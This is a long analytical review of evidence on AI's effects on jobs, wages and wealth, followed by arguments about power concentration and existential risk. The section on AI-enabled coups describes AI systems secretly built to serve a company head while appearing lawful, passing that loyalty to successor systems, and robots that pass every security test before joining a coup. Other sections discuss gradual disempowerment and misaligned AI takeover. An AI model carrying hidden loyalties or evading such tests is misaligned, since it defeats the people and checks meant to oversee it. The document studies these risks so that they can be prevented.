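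A bad job market for graduates could therefore explain much of the shortfall. But AI is good at the written knowledge that universities teach, so controlling for education may also remove some of AI's real effect. Other evidence suggests that AI is at least partly responsible. Young workers in jobs that need no degree show a similar divergence, and the losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them rather than to help them with the work.

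### What Danish records add

ADP's records don't show which firms use AI. Danish researchers can find out by linking surveys to official records of everyone's job and pay. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They worked in eleven occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching. The study compared how earnings and hours changed after November 2022 for chatbot users and non-users in the same occupation. The estimated effect was about zero, and the study could rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. Even people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day earned no more as a result.

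Young people's employment also fell in exposed Danish occupations, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. This is evidence against AI as the cause, but it isn't decisive. A firm that expects AI to do its junior work soon might stop hiring juniors before it adopts any AI, so employment could fall at similar rates in firms that had adopted AI and firms that hadn't.

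*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a newer working paper from Denmark's central bank, did find a difference between adopters and non-adopters. It compared employment at each firm that first used AI in 2023 with the firm's earlier trend. Relative to trend, employment at adopters was 6 percent lower than at non-adopters after two years, and 11 percent lower by late 2025. The whole gap came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time workers. These firms hired less rather than laying people off, and the shortfall was 25 percent in occupations exposed to AI, compared with 7 percent in others. Wages did not change.

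Timing probably explains much of the disagreement. Humlum and Vestergaard's records stop in December 2024, before most of the gap that Bonin and colleagues measured had opened. The newer result makes it more likely that AI is reducing hiring, but the shrinking firms that use AI employ too few people to affect the national total. Industries exposed to AI have lost jobs as a whole, and Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that loss to firms adopting AI.

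### Is AI holding down pay?

Two other studies find that AI is affecting pay, but they disagree about whose. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), by the investment firm Apollo, compares wage growth in more and less exposed occupations before and after 2023. Fortune (2026) reported that real wages grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly in highly exposed occupations, with no significant change in employment. The lowest-paid quarter of workers fell behind by 10.7 points, while the best-paid quarter saw no significant effect. Apollo estimates that 5.8 million workers lose at least $28 billion a year in total, or about $4,800 each.

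If Apollo is right, AI is already widening wage gaps. But only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as highly exposed, so a slump in one or two of them for reasons unrelated to AI could produce much of the result. Apollo's finding also conflicts with the ADP records, in which employers adjusted hiring rather than base pay.

In Beijing the losses seem to fall on highly skilled workers. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares neighbourhoods by their exposure to AI, which is highest in the city's core districts. Since 2023 wages have stagnated in the most exposed neighbourhoods, even though highly skilled workers keep moving there. The researchers attribute this to simpler tasks and more competition for the same jobs. Stagnant pay for skilled workers would narrow wage gaps, but with little benefit to anyone.

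### Layoffs and call centres

Layoffs are a poor guide to AI's effects, although public debate pays more attention to them. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count leaves out vacancies that firms never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave, and the payroll studies suggest that most of the adjustment happens there. Goldman's model put the net loss in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June 2026.

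The monthly figures also swing too much to measure what AI can do. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced job cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, about 40 percent of all cuts announced that month, but only 1,265 in October. A decline in AI's capabilities can't account for a drop that large, so changes in business conditions, or in what employers choose to say about their cuts, must explain much of it.

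AI has also created jobs. Goldman estimates that construction employment connected with data centres was 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, though these jobs end when the building is finished. It sees job losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology roles. For now, the AI boom may be helping electricians at the expense of some office workers. The effects are hard to see in the economy as a whole. Yale University's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October 2026, as EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

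Call centres are one industry where employment has fallen worldwide. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reports that the number of call-centre workers is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarters since 2009, only the latest eight show a year-on-year fall in employment. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. This timing is consistent with AI being a cause but does not prove it, since companies were also cutting costs in other ways.

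### Does AI help weaker or stronger workers?

Among people who already have a job, AI often helps the least experienced most. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) describes a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant. The assistant, trained on millions of past conversations, including those of the firm's best agents, suggested questions to ask and ways to explain things. Productivity rose by 15 percent on average and by about 30 percent for less experienced and less skilled agents. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with six months' experience who didn't. Leigh also cites a randomized experiment in which access to AI closed about three quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers.

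The labour economist David Autor has cited results like these as a sign that AI could raise middle-class wages and reduce inequality. *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, warns that evidence from within occupations may not hold for the whole economy. It cites estimates that earlier automation caused about 50 to 70 percent of the rise in American wage inequality over the past 40 years.

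An AI assistant could narrow the gap between workers and still reduce hiring. Suppose a support team has five novices who each solve two problems an hour and five veterans who each solve three, for a total of 25. An assistant raises the novices' rate by 30 percent, to 2.6, but doesn't change the veterans' rate. The gap between novices and veterans shrinks by more than half. The team can now solve 28 problems an hour, so if customers still bring only 25, the firm needs only four novices. A study of the remaining agents would show more equality but would not count the person who was never hired. If cheaper support brought in enough new customers, the firm would keep all ten agents.

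This could be why AI helps novices at work while employers hire fewer of them. In the ADP data, occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks had weaker employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of such use. Occupations where people mainly use AI as an aid had slightly stronger growth for workers over 40.

Evidence that AI directly helps stronger performers is more limited. EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap* (2026) reported on research into economists' output, based on publication records, text analysis and a survey of 227 economists. More exposure to AI went with a smaller gap between economists with more and less research support, but a larger gap between senior and junior economists. AI use was not randomly assigned, so senior economists who use it may differ in other ways.

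Users may also have been ahead from the start. In Denmark, chatbot users whose employers encouraged the tools earned about 9 percent more than comparable non-users at workplaces without encouragement, and had done so before chatbots existed. The one hopeful exception to the lack of any pay effect was among users who changed occupation. Users were somewhat more likely to do this, often moving into IT support and office work that doesn't require formal qualifications. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers' did, but they were too few to raise the average, and they may have been about to do well anyway.

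Pay may also pull apart between people who build AI and people who compete with it. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which both kinds of worker are needed to make AI, but AI can replace only the second kind elsewhere. While firms use both AI and replaceable workers for the same tasks, the two must cost the same. In a competitive market, AI's price also equals the cost of the labour that goes into it. Putting these together gives the ratio of builders' pay to replaceable workers' pay:

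Pay ratio = (cA)^(1/b)

Here A is the productivity of AI production, b is the builders' share of the cost of making AI, and c is a constant that depends on b. If b is one half, doubling A quadruples the pay ratio, however many workers of each kind there are. Builders' pay then grows faster than the economy, and replaceable workers' pay falls in absolute terms. This theory covers only one way AI could affect inequality, and base pay in American and Danish records has been stable, with little sign so far of the predicted fall.

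### Wages could become more equal while wealth becomes less so

In *AI Adoption and Inequality*, International Monetary Fund economists Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) estimate how AI affects both wages and wealth. They start from a British survey of 28,588 employees between 2016 and 2020. About 60 percent of workers near the 90th percentile of income had jobs highly exposed to AI, compared with 15 percent near the 10th. Earlier automation, by contrast, mostly affected low-paid workers.

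They feed these patterns into a model that treats every occupation as a bundle of tasks and in which new technology lets capital do more of those tasks. Suppose machines can do 40 percent of a lawyer's tasks, and AI raises this to 50 percent. Lawyers' share of what their occupation earns drops from 60 to 50 percent, a fall of one sixth. If AI also makes the economy 10 percent richer, lawyers' pay falls by about 8 percent. A cleaner whose tasks stay the same gets the full 10 percent rise, so wages become more equal.

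Wealth inequality rises, however, because savings don't fully keep up with the new demand for capital, so the return on capital rises. Say the lawyer used to earn £100,000 in wages and £50,000 from investments. Wages fall to about £92,000, but if investment income rises by half, to £75,000, the lawyer's total income rises by 11 percent, slightly more than the cleaner's. The lawyer can reinvest the extra return, which widens the wealth gap because the cleaner has nothing invested.

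Rockall and colleagues project these changes in the Gini coefficient for Britain, in percentage points, where one point is 0.01:

| Scenario | Wages | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation, 1980–2014 | +2.05 | +6.89 |
| AI that only replaces workers, 2014–2048 | −1.73 | +7.18 |
| AI that also raises the value of some workers' remaining tasks | −0.22 | A similar rise |

The narrowing of wages is fragile. It nearly disappears in the last row because high earners tend to do work that AI makes more valuable, such as work that needs a person to take responsibility. The early evidence also doesn't fit it well. In the ADP records, the workers losing out are in their early twenties, while experienced workers in the same occupations, who are usually better paid, have so far kept their jobs and pay.

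Wealth inequality still rises under these changes to the model, but the size of the rise is largely assumed. Rockall and colleagues suppose that AI will raise the capital share by as much between 2014 and 2048 as automation did between 1980 and 2014. Workers in their model also cannot lose their jobs or change occupation. In a version where firms choose how much AI to adopt, they adopt more because replacing expensive workers saves more money, and wealth inequality grows further. In this version, a 15 percent tax on capital would lower the wealth Gini by 3.7 points but reduce output by 26.9 percent. That is a very large loss for a modest tax, and it depends on how strongly firms in the model cut back on AI when capital becomes more expensive.

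Economists can observe who stands to gain from AI. In the British survey, high earners had the most wealth and kept more of it in shares, corporate bonds and pensions whose value depends on the market. Lower earners' savings were mostly in safer forms, such as houses, cash and pensions with a guaranteed payout. Share ownership is even more unequal in the United States, as Trammell and Patel's figures showed. Ordinary savers can rarely invest in private AI companies.

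These figures describe ownership, mostly from before the AI boom, and don't measure what AI has added to anyone's fortune. Lichtenberg reports that companies worldwide will spend more than a trillion dollars on AI-related investment in 2026, and that American investment in AI hardware is 697 billion dollars a year above its 2022 level. People who already own shares will get most of the return if that spending pays off and bear most of the losses if it doesn't, in which case wealth inequality could fall for a while.

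### Rich and poor countries

Predictions about the gap between rich and poor countries are mostly pessimistic. Rich countries have the skilled workers and digital infrastructure to benefit sooner, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research by an international group of experts. It cites an estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. In the United States, the share of workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30 percent in December 2024 to 46 percent by mid-2025. But fast adoption does not necessarily bring large gains. Danish workers use chatbots about as much as Americans do, and two years of use left their average earnings unchanged.

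Exported office work is a more direct test, because it has been one way for poorer countries to earn money from richer ones. Leigh warns that cheap machine expertise threatens this trade in India and the Philippines. Revelio Labs found that in middle-income countries, call-centre employment rose along with other office work until ChatGPT appeared. Since then, it has stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing.

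The Philippines does not fit this pattern yet. Its call centres and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of nearly 4 percent, to reach 1.68 million. In *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026), the economist JC Punongbayan points out that firms might have hired even more without AI. The figures come from the industry's own association, which has also cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks this is partly because the old target was too ambitious. Proposed American restrictions on foreign call centres could also be discouraging expansion, so a slowdown would not by itself be evidence about AI.

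Revelio Labs found that only 10.8 percent of call-centre workers in middle-income countries who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success (helping clients get more from a product), software or data work, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half moved into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Call centres have given women and young people in particular a way into formal office work, and the better-paid jobs that are still growing have not replaced it.

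### Early effects and lasting ranks

These studies show that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, and that small Danish firms apparently hire fewer people after adopting it. But the studies cover at most a few years, and stratification takes decades to show, so they cannot test whether a person's place in society is becoming fixed. As with Ann and Ben, one year's figures look the same whether the young people who missed a first job catch up by 35 or never do.

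There are some early hints about how long the damage lasts. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's finding that people who lose jobs exposed to AI take about five weeks longer to find another, with workers aged 35 and over hit hardest. This doesn't show whether the damage lasts a lifetime, and effects on inheritance will take even longer to observe. Someone who was 22 when ChatGPT came out will be 52 in 2052, and may not have passed on any wealth by then.

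The small effects so far are also weak evidence against the forecasts of hereditary ownership, because those forecasts concern an economy that no longer needs workers. Danish accountants who use chatbots are still needed to do the accounts, so their steady pay shows only how AI affects pay when it assists workers. Their pay would have been just as steady in 2024 whether full automation was ten years away or impossible.

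## Can extreme inequality itself be a catastrophe?

A fully automated world with hereditary owners could be an existential catastrophe even if it were peaceful and its poorest members lived better than most people do now. Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to end intelligent life from Earth or to "permanently and drastically destroy its potential for future desirable development" (quoted in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho 2025). An unequal world would fit this definition only if it wasted most of what humanity could have become and people lost every means of correcting it.

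### Severe, permanent and beyond correction

Present inequality is severe but far less extreme than this. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) notes that over 800 million people live on less than 3 dollars a day and almost 6 billion live in countries without free and fair elections. But no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 percent. Over 2 billion people live in electoral democracies, and global income inequality is falling.

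The loss from concentrating power depends partly on who ends up in charge. *The value of moral diversity* points out that if fewer people hold power, fewer systems of values will probably shape the future. People with different values can bargain, each giving way on what matters less to them, and disagreement may also help them notice their mistakes. A small ruling group would miss out on much of this, so concentrated power makes a drastic loss more likely. However, moral diversity also has costs, and a small group with good values might use the future well.

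Permanence in Bostrom's sense is a very demanding condition, and a regime can ruin several generations without meeting it. Suppose an unequal order has a 5 percent chance of ending each decade. It then has about a 60 percent chance of lasting a century, but only a 0.6 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need a chance of ending of only about 0.1 percent per decade.

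Unequal social orders have ended because people voted, went on strike or refused to shoot protesters, or because a ruler died or lost a war. AI would have to make nearly all of these ineffective before such an order could become permanent.

### Having less money and having no say

Some people could become far richer than others without most people losing their say over how society runs, and the reverse is also possible. A dictator could pay every citizen the same generous dividend and take no more than anyone else. The Gini coefficient of income would be 0, but nobody could vote the dictator out. In another country, a few families might own nearly everything while voters could still tax them at 90 percent whenever they chose. The dictatorship is closer to an existential catastrophe, even though its incomes are equal.

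Rudolf Laine's essay on capital and AI is mostly about people losing their say. Laine thinks AI could create enough wealth to end material poverty even if the rich gave away very little. Suppose American billionaires spent 1 percent of their wealth on people abroad. Laine calculates that their wealth would have to double 16 times, growing roughly 70,000-fold, for that 1 percent to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. This would take eight years if their wealth doubled every six months.

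Money would not replace the influence people now get from their work. Today even the very rich struggle to buy talent. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has dominated it. Laine attributes this to SpaceX's exceptional people and intense culture. If the best engineer is an AI system, anyone with enough computers can run thousands of copies. Money would then buy results much more reliably, and a talented person without money would have little to bargain with.

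Governments would also have less reason to care about their citizens. Laine gives three explanations for why states have treated people better over the past few centuries: moral ideas changed, countries could afford more, and states that educated their people and gave them some freedom became stronger than their rivals. Laine thinks people underrate this last explanation, which stops applying once AI runs the economy and the army. Citizens might still receive a basic income, but only as long as the government chose to pay it.

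Laine added a note explaining that the essay was about humanity's collective position and whether society could still change, after many readers took it to be about inequality between people. A later version became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays whose title alludes to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments funded by oil to neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need. Laine's best case is a society like Norway's but much richer, more unequal and very static, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone can change anything. In the worst case, institutions keep choosing AI power over human welfare until people die out.

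This argument depends on how far modern states treat people decently because they need them, which Laine considers an open question. Norway is some evidence against the theory, since its government still answers to voters after decades of oil income. Democratic institutions can therefore outlast one of the incentives that supported them. But oil replaced only some of the taxes Norwegians would have paid, and the state still needed soldiers, police and civil servants, who could refuse an unlawful order.

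### An elite that no longer needs workers

Carvalho describes how an elite could stop needing everyone else. If advanced AI stays expensive to build and its methods stay secret, a few companies could control much of the world's mental work. Governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals would exempt these companies from ordinary rules. The companies would then buy up energy, logistics and other industries, in what Carvalho calls an "AI black hole", and become part of the security state. They could punish a country by cutting off its AI, which would have much the same effect as a national strike.

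The rich have always needed other people's labour and skill. Carvalho expects that once AI and robots provide both, elites will have an incentive to dismantle public education and no incentive to support a basic income. They might withdraw into isolated households and stop feeling part of the same nation as everyone else. At the extreme, they might see no reason for other people to exist, since robots would provide the same services with less energy.

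People could also become less capable as AI improves. Someone who expects to compete with AI has less reason to spend years learning a skill, and sees fewer people succeed by doing so. Carvalho argues that this could make people obsolete even at tasks where they would otherwise have kept an advantage. Go provides evidence for and against this. Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, later retired, saying that even the best human player could not defeat AI. Other players studied the machines' moves and changed how they played, and in 2023 one of them beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses.

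Carvalho thinks the closest precedent for this scenario is what happened to indigenous societies under colonialism, when new technology disrupted their way of life and alienated them from their own culture. He presents it as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with extreme consequences. Most people would become destitute and might not survive, so it would be a catastrophe by almost any standard. Unlike Trammell and Patel, who forecast explosive growth, Carvalho thinks output could shrink dramatically.

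The corporate takeover in this scenario requires a "moat", something that stops rivals from cheaply catching up with the best AI models. Without one, no company could withhold AI from a country, because the country would go to a competitor. But even with hundreds of AI companies, elites could stop needing workers and people could stop learning skills. Carvalho's main economic remedy, competition policy that limits how much of the economy anyone controls, would therefore deal with only part of the danger. He also proposes choosing some legislators by lot, which would keep ordinary people in government even if elites no longer needed them.

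### Losing influence without anyone taking it

Carvalho describes an elite that acts knowingly. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a process that doesn't require anyone to intend harm. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they depend on human work and thought. They consider this dependence more important than deliberate steering, such as voting or boycotting a company, but easy to overlook because it has always been there.

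A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas supply it for wages, and because someone pays for the customer's own work. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of American GDP, and people can afford it mainly because they work. If AI does the work, money no longer flows mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers want to buy.

People might at first become richer while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose people's total income grows tenfold while the economy grows a thousandfold. Their share of the economy falls by 99 percent, and most production serves other purposes. If prices stay the same, they are still ten times richer. But if AI-run businesses bid up the prices of land and energy a thousandfold, people can afford only a hundredth as much of either as before. Kulveit and colleagues use the term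 absolute disempowerment for when people struggle to meet basic needs in what looks like a wealthy economy.

Governments have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and everyday obedience to the law. Even autocracies have had to educate their workers to compete, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies after two generations. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to give its citizens representation.

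Culture has had a similar safeguard. An ideology needs living believers, so one that destroys its community tends to disappear too. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another, a harmful ideology could spread even while it ruined the people around it. AI could also produce propaganda and entertainment faster than people could learn to resist them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes would reinforce one another. For example, a government might propose a tax on AI to protect jobs, and companies that have grown rich by replacing workers might lobby against it and fund a persuasive media campaign. If the tax fails, more firms automate, and the treasury comes to rely on AI profits. When workers next ask for help, they have less money to campaign with, the government has less reason to listen, and the public has heard years of arguments that human jobs are wasteful.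 A company or country that refused to replace workers with AI would fall behind competitors that did.

If people permanently lost the ability to direct resources or influence events, that would be an existential catastrophe, even if they lived comfortably. This could happen without extreme inequality between people. Kulveit and colleagues stress that much of the power could pass to AI systems, which would make decisions too fast and complex for anyone to supervise. Rich people might lose control almost as completely as poor people. Inequality could speed up this loss of control, because the owners who profit from automation would have the most money to defend it.

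One weakness of this account is that it requires AI to keep advancing while the society around it deteriorates. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues, like similar ones, assumes uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is unsafe because customers without incomes would stop buying, angry voters could block data centres, and unrest could cut off the supply of chips. Any of these might halt the process while people could still reverse it.

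However, the warning might come late. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for years and then collapse shortly before full automation. Voters whose pay was rising would have little reason to demand a halt. Competition between countries would also make stopping harder, since a government that blocked its own data centres couldn't block those of its rivals. Both points make it less certain that a crisis would interrupt progress, but they don't show that progress would continue through a severe one.

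### Taking power deliberately

A small group could also deliberately use AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers who are willing to fight, officials who carry out orders, and workers who keep the economy going. A coup can fail because enough of them refuse.

AI could remove this obstacle if a leader replaced soldiers and officials with systems that obeyed only the leader. Militaries might be cautious about autonomous weapons, but competition with other countries could push them to deploy such weapons without proper safeguards. After a coup, AI could also do strikers' work, so a general strike would have no effect. The new ruler could then replace the people who had helped with the coup and would no longer depend on anyone.

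The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might instruct AI researchers to build the next generation of systems so that they served the head while appearing to obey the law. Those systems could pass the loyalty on to the successors they helped design. If the army bought robots from the company, the robots might pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Davidson and colleagues think company leaders pose the greatest risk of secret loyalty, especially if AI has already replaced the employees who might have noticed. A few people with exclusive access to the most capable systems could also use them to develop weapons, plan strategy and hack opponents long before anyone openly attempted a coup.

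*AI-enabled coups* (2025), a shorter post by the same team, compares this with the more familiar fear that AI will seize power for itself. In both cases people build superhuman AI and it takes over, but in a coup it acts on the goals of a small group rather than its own. The report is about seizing a country, but the post suggests that someone who controlled the country with the best AI could then take over the world. That step matters to whether a coup would be an existential catastrophe, because a world government, unlike a dictatorship in one country, would have no foreign rivals that could defeat it or offer refuge to its opponents.

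nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, has tried to estimate how likely something like this is. The post appeared in November 2026 in the newsletter of Forethought, the research organization that published the report on coups. It gives about a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people in charge of it intend.

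Presidents, prime ministers or dictators play a part in more than half of this risk. In the most likely scenarios, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or a democratic leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8 percent, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and stop it.

Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that both assumptions hold should count the figure as only about 12 percentage points of overall risk, plus whatever risk there is in other futures. nonplus gives wide ranges and explains that the estimates combine gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. Such a model can make guesses consistent, but it can't show that they are right.

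The 23 percent estimate is also about control, not wealth. It would include twenty rulers who shared their wealth equally with the rest of the world, but not a million families who owned nearly everything. It is therefore not an estimate of how likely Trammell and Patel's hereditary owners are, and other researchers' probabilities for power concentration may refer to still other outcomes.

### Could voters put it right?

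A rich and very unequal society might still reform itself. Industrialization caused upheaval, but the industrial countries responded by giving everyone the vote and building welfare states. An automated country would have far more wealth to redistribute, and people without jobs would have more time for politics. If voters kept their power, they could reduce even a Gini coefficient of 0.9.

Carvalho replies that governments built welfare states largely to prevent socialist revolutions. Workers could threaten revolution because factories and armies depended on them. Laine also draws on *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which found that large reductions in inequality came from total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemics, and almost never from peaceful political choice. Several of these reduced inequality partly because people were needed. For example, a plague can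 raise wages by making workers scarce, but not if robots could replace the workers who died.

Elections could continue without giving people much control. Hadshar described one such future to Zershaaneh Qureshi in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in December 2025. The candidate who offers the most attractive material benefits wins, and people accept this because they are getting rich. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone else reads and believes. All of this happens without a coup or any change in the law. But voters could still elect someone else if they found out what was happening and cared enough, so the arrangement would become permanent only if the oligarchs could reliably prevent that.

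*By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* makes the stronger claim that democracy cannot survive superintelligence, even if the superintelligence does what it is told. Democracy relies on a balance of power in which no single person can do too much damage. If the head of a military research programme controlled a superintelligent system and decided to take over, nobody could stop them. This is plausible if one system is far ahead of the others. If several groups had systems of similar ability, each could resist the rest, and a balance of power might survive.

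Voters in many countries still have control while the rules for advanced AI are being decided, which is the strongest evidence that they could keep it. Hadshar points out that people have centuries of experience with checks and balances, and suggests ensuring that several branches of government have access to the best AI. Laine likewise wants people to secure good institutions while their work still gives them leverage. Reforms made in this period might last for the same reason a bad order might, because a later ruler would find it hard to overturn AI that enforces the law against everyone. Extreme inequality would be dangerous in this period even if nobody was poor, because a few very rich people would have the means and motive to block these reforms.

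### Could governments restrain the companies?

The low estimate for company-led takeovers depends on governments being able and willing to intervene. They currently have armies, courts and control over electricity supplies, and no AI company has any of these. Competition between AI companies also helps. Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another, so a government that falls out with one can turn to the others.

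Cotra doubts that this will last. Governments will need AI to find software flaws, detect fraud and defend against other countries' AI-run weapons, and could become wholly dependent on the companies that supply it. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, a lead of a few months could become enormous. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has considered a similar outcome, in which a single company becomes powerful enough to shut out every competitor, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames* (2026).

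Governments may also choose not to use the power they have. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties.

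When the American government did pressure a company, it sought to remove a restriction. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic is still contesting it. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*.

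The dispute suggests that governments can restrain AI companies, at least for now, which supports the low estimate for company-led takeovers. It is less reassuring about governments. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that human limitations have always constrained American presidents' power, even as it grew, and that AI removes those constraints. A president who depends on thousands of officials has to persuade or replace those who object, but AI systems could carry out every order without objection. A state strong enough to control the companies could therefore become the main danger, as it is in the Forethought estimate.

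### What if nobody controls the AI?

Misaligned AI could make all these questions about human owners and rulers irrelevant. Thompson made much the same objection to the forecast of hereditary owners. A would-be dictator whose AI had goals of its own would lose power along with everyone else. The Forethought estimate and most forecasts of permanent human inequality exclude this case by assuming that people have solved alignment.

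The objection lowers the probability of permanent human inequality but does not rule it out. The more likely alignment is to succeed, the more it matters who gives AI systems their orders. Someone who puts the chance of solving alignment at 80 percent has much more reason to worry about oligarchs than someone who puts it at 10 percent. Since nobody knows yet whether alignment will be solved, the same person could reasonably worry about both oligarchs and misaligned AI.

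It may also be hard to tell human takeovers from AI takeovers. *New 80k problem profile* reports two complaints about separating them: most takeovers are likely to involve both people and AI seeking power, and humanity may lose most of the value of the future in either case. A general who gives AI control of the army to win a coup might find afterwards that the AI no longer follows orders. Gradual disempowerment blurs the distinction further, because owners could keep their legal titles for years after AI systems began making all the decisions.

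## Does reducing one risk make the other better or worse?

Extreme inequality would probably make a catastrophe more likely, though nobody has measured by how much. Measures against catastrophe could reduce or worsen inequality, depending mainly on who keeps using the most capable AI while everyone else waits.

Most of these links rest on argument. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 academic works and sorted the risks described in them into 13 categories, including economic disruption, concentrated power and loss of control over AI. They suggest that these risks could amplify one another, but they recorded other people's claims without judging whether those claims were plausible.

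### Inequality as a risk factor

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one, without being a catastrophe itself. For example, a war between great powers might not end civilization, but it could push them to build and use worse weapons.

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) propose that AI was already a risk factor before ChatGPT appeared. Technology companies had become powerful enough to resist governments. In 2021, Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia when the government planned to make technology companies pay for news. Recommendation algorithms can polarize voters, whose representatives then refuse to compromise on laws against serious dangers. People who distrust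 the authorities may refuse vaccines in a pandemic.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer this as a hypothesis. Evidence supports parts of it, such as the spread of COVID-19 misinformation on social media. But they write about power and information rather than income, and they don't test whether inequality itself causes distrust.

Inequality could matter even if it only modestly weakens a society's ability to contain an attack. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an AI-assisted attack severe enough to start a general collapse, and a fairly united society would fail to contain it one time in ten. The chance of collapse is then 1 percent. If inequality raises the failure rate to two in ten, the chance of collapse doubles to 2 percent, even though the attack is no more likely.

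Social unity would help against some catastrophes much more than others. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, in which the catastrophe is one abrupt event such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, from accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until it can't recover from the next shock. A united society would have little advantage against a superintelligent system that could defeat any response, but it might stop a blackout from turning into a civil war.

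Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a basic income, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Surveillance and fake media have destroyed trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments overwhelmed by crises at home can't cooperate to prevent regional conflicts from growing into larger wars.

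The story shows how inequality could contribute to a collapse, but not how much. Several other things go wrong at once, and a blackout across three continents might be nearly as deadly in an equal society. Earlier civilizations have also collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is so closely connected that failures spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. That explains why a collapse might be global, but not why survivors could never rebuild. Connections also let countries help each other, as when vaccines from a few countries eventually reached most others.

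### Public pressure

Inequality could also weaken the pressure that makes powerful people more careful. Britain ended its slave trade at great expense, and on one interpretation, public opinion and the conscience of the elite did more to end it than the bargaining power of the enslaved. If reform usually works like that, it could still happen when incomes are very unequal, as long as elections and the law still worked. But great wealth makes both easier to subvert. Other interpretations give more credit to the resistance of the oppressed, so the history doesn't settle how unequal a society can become before reform fails.

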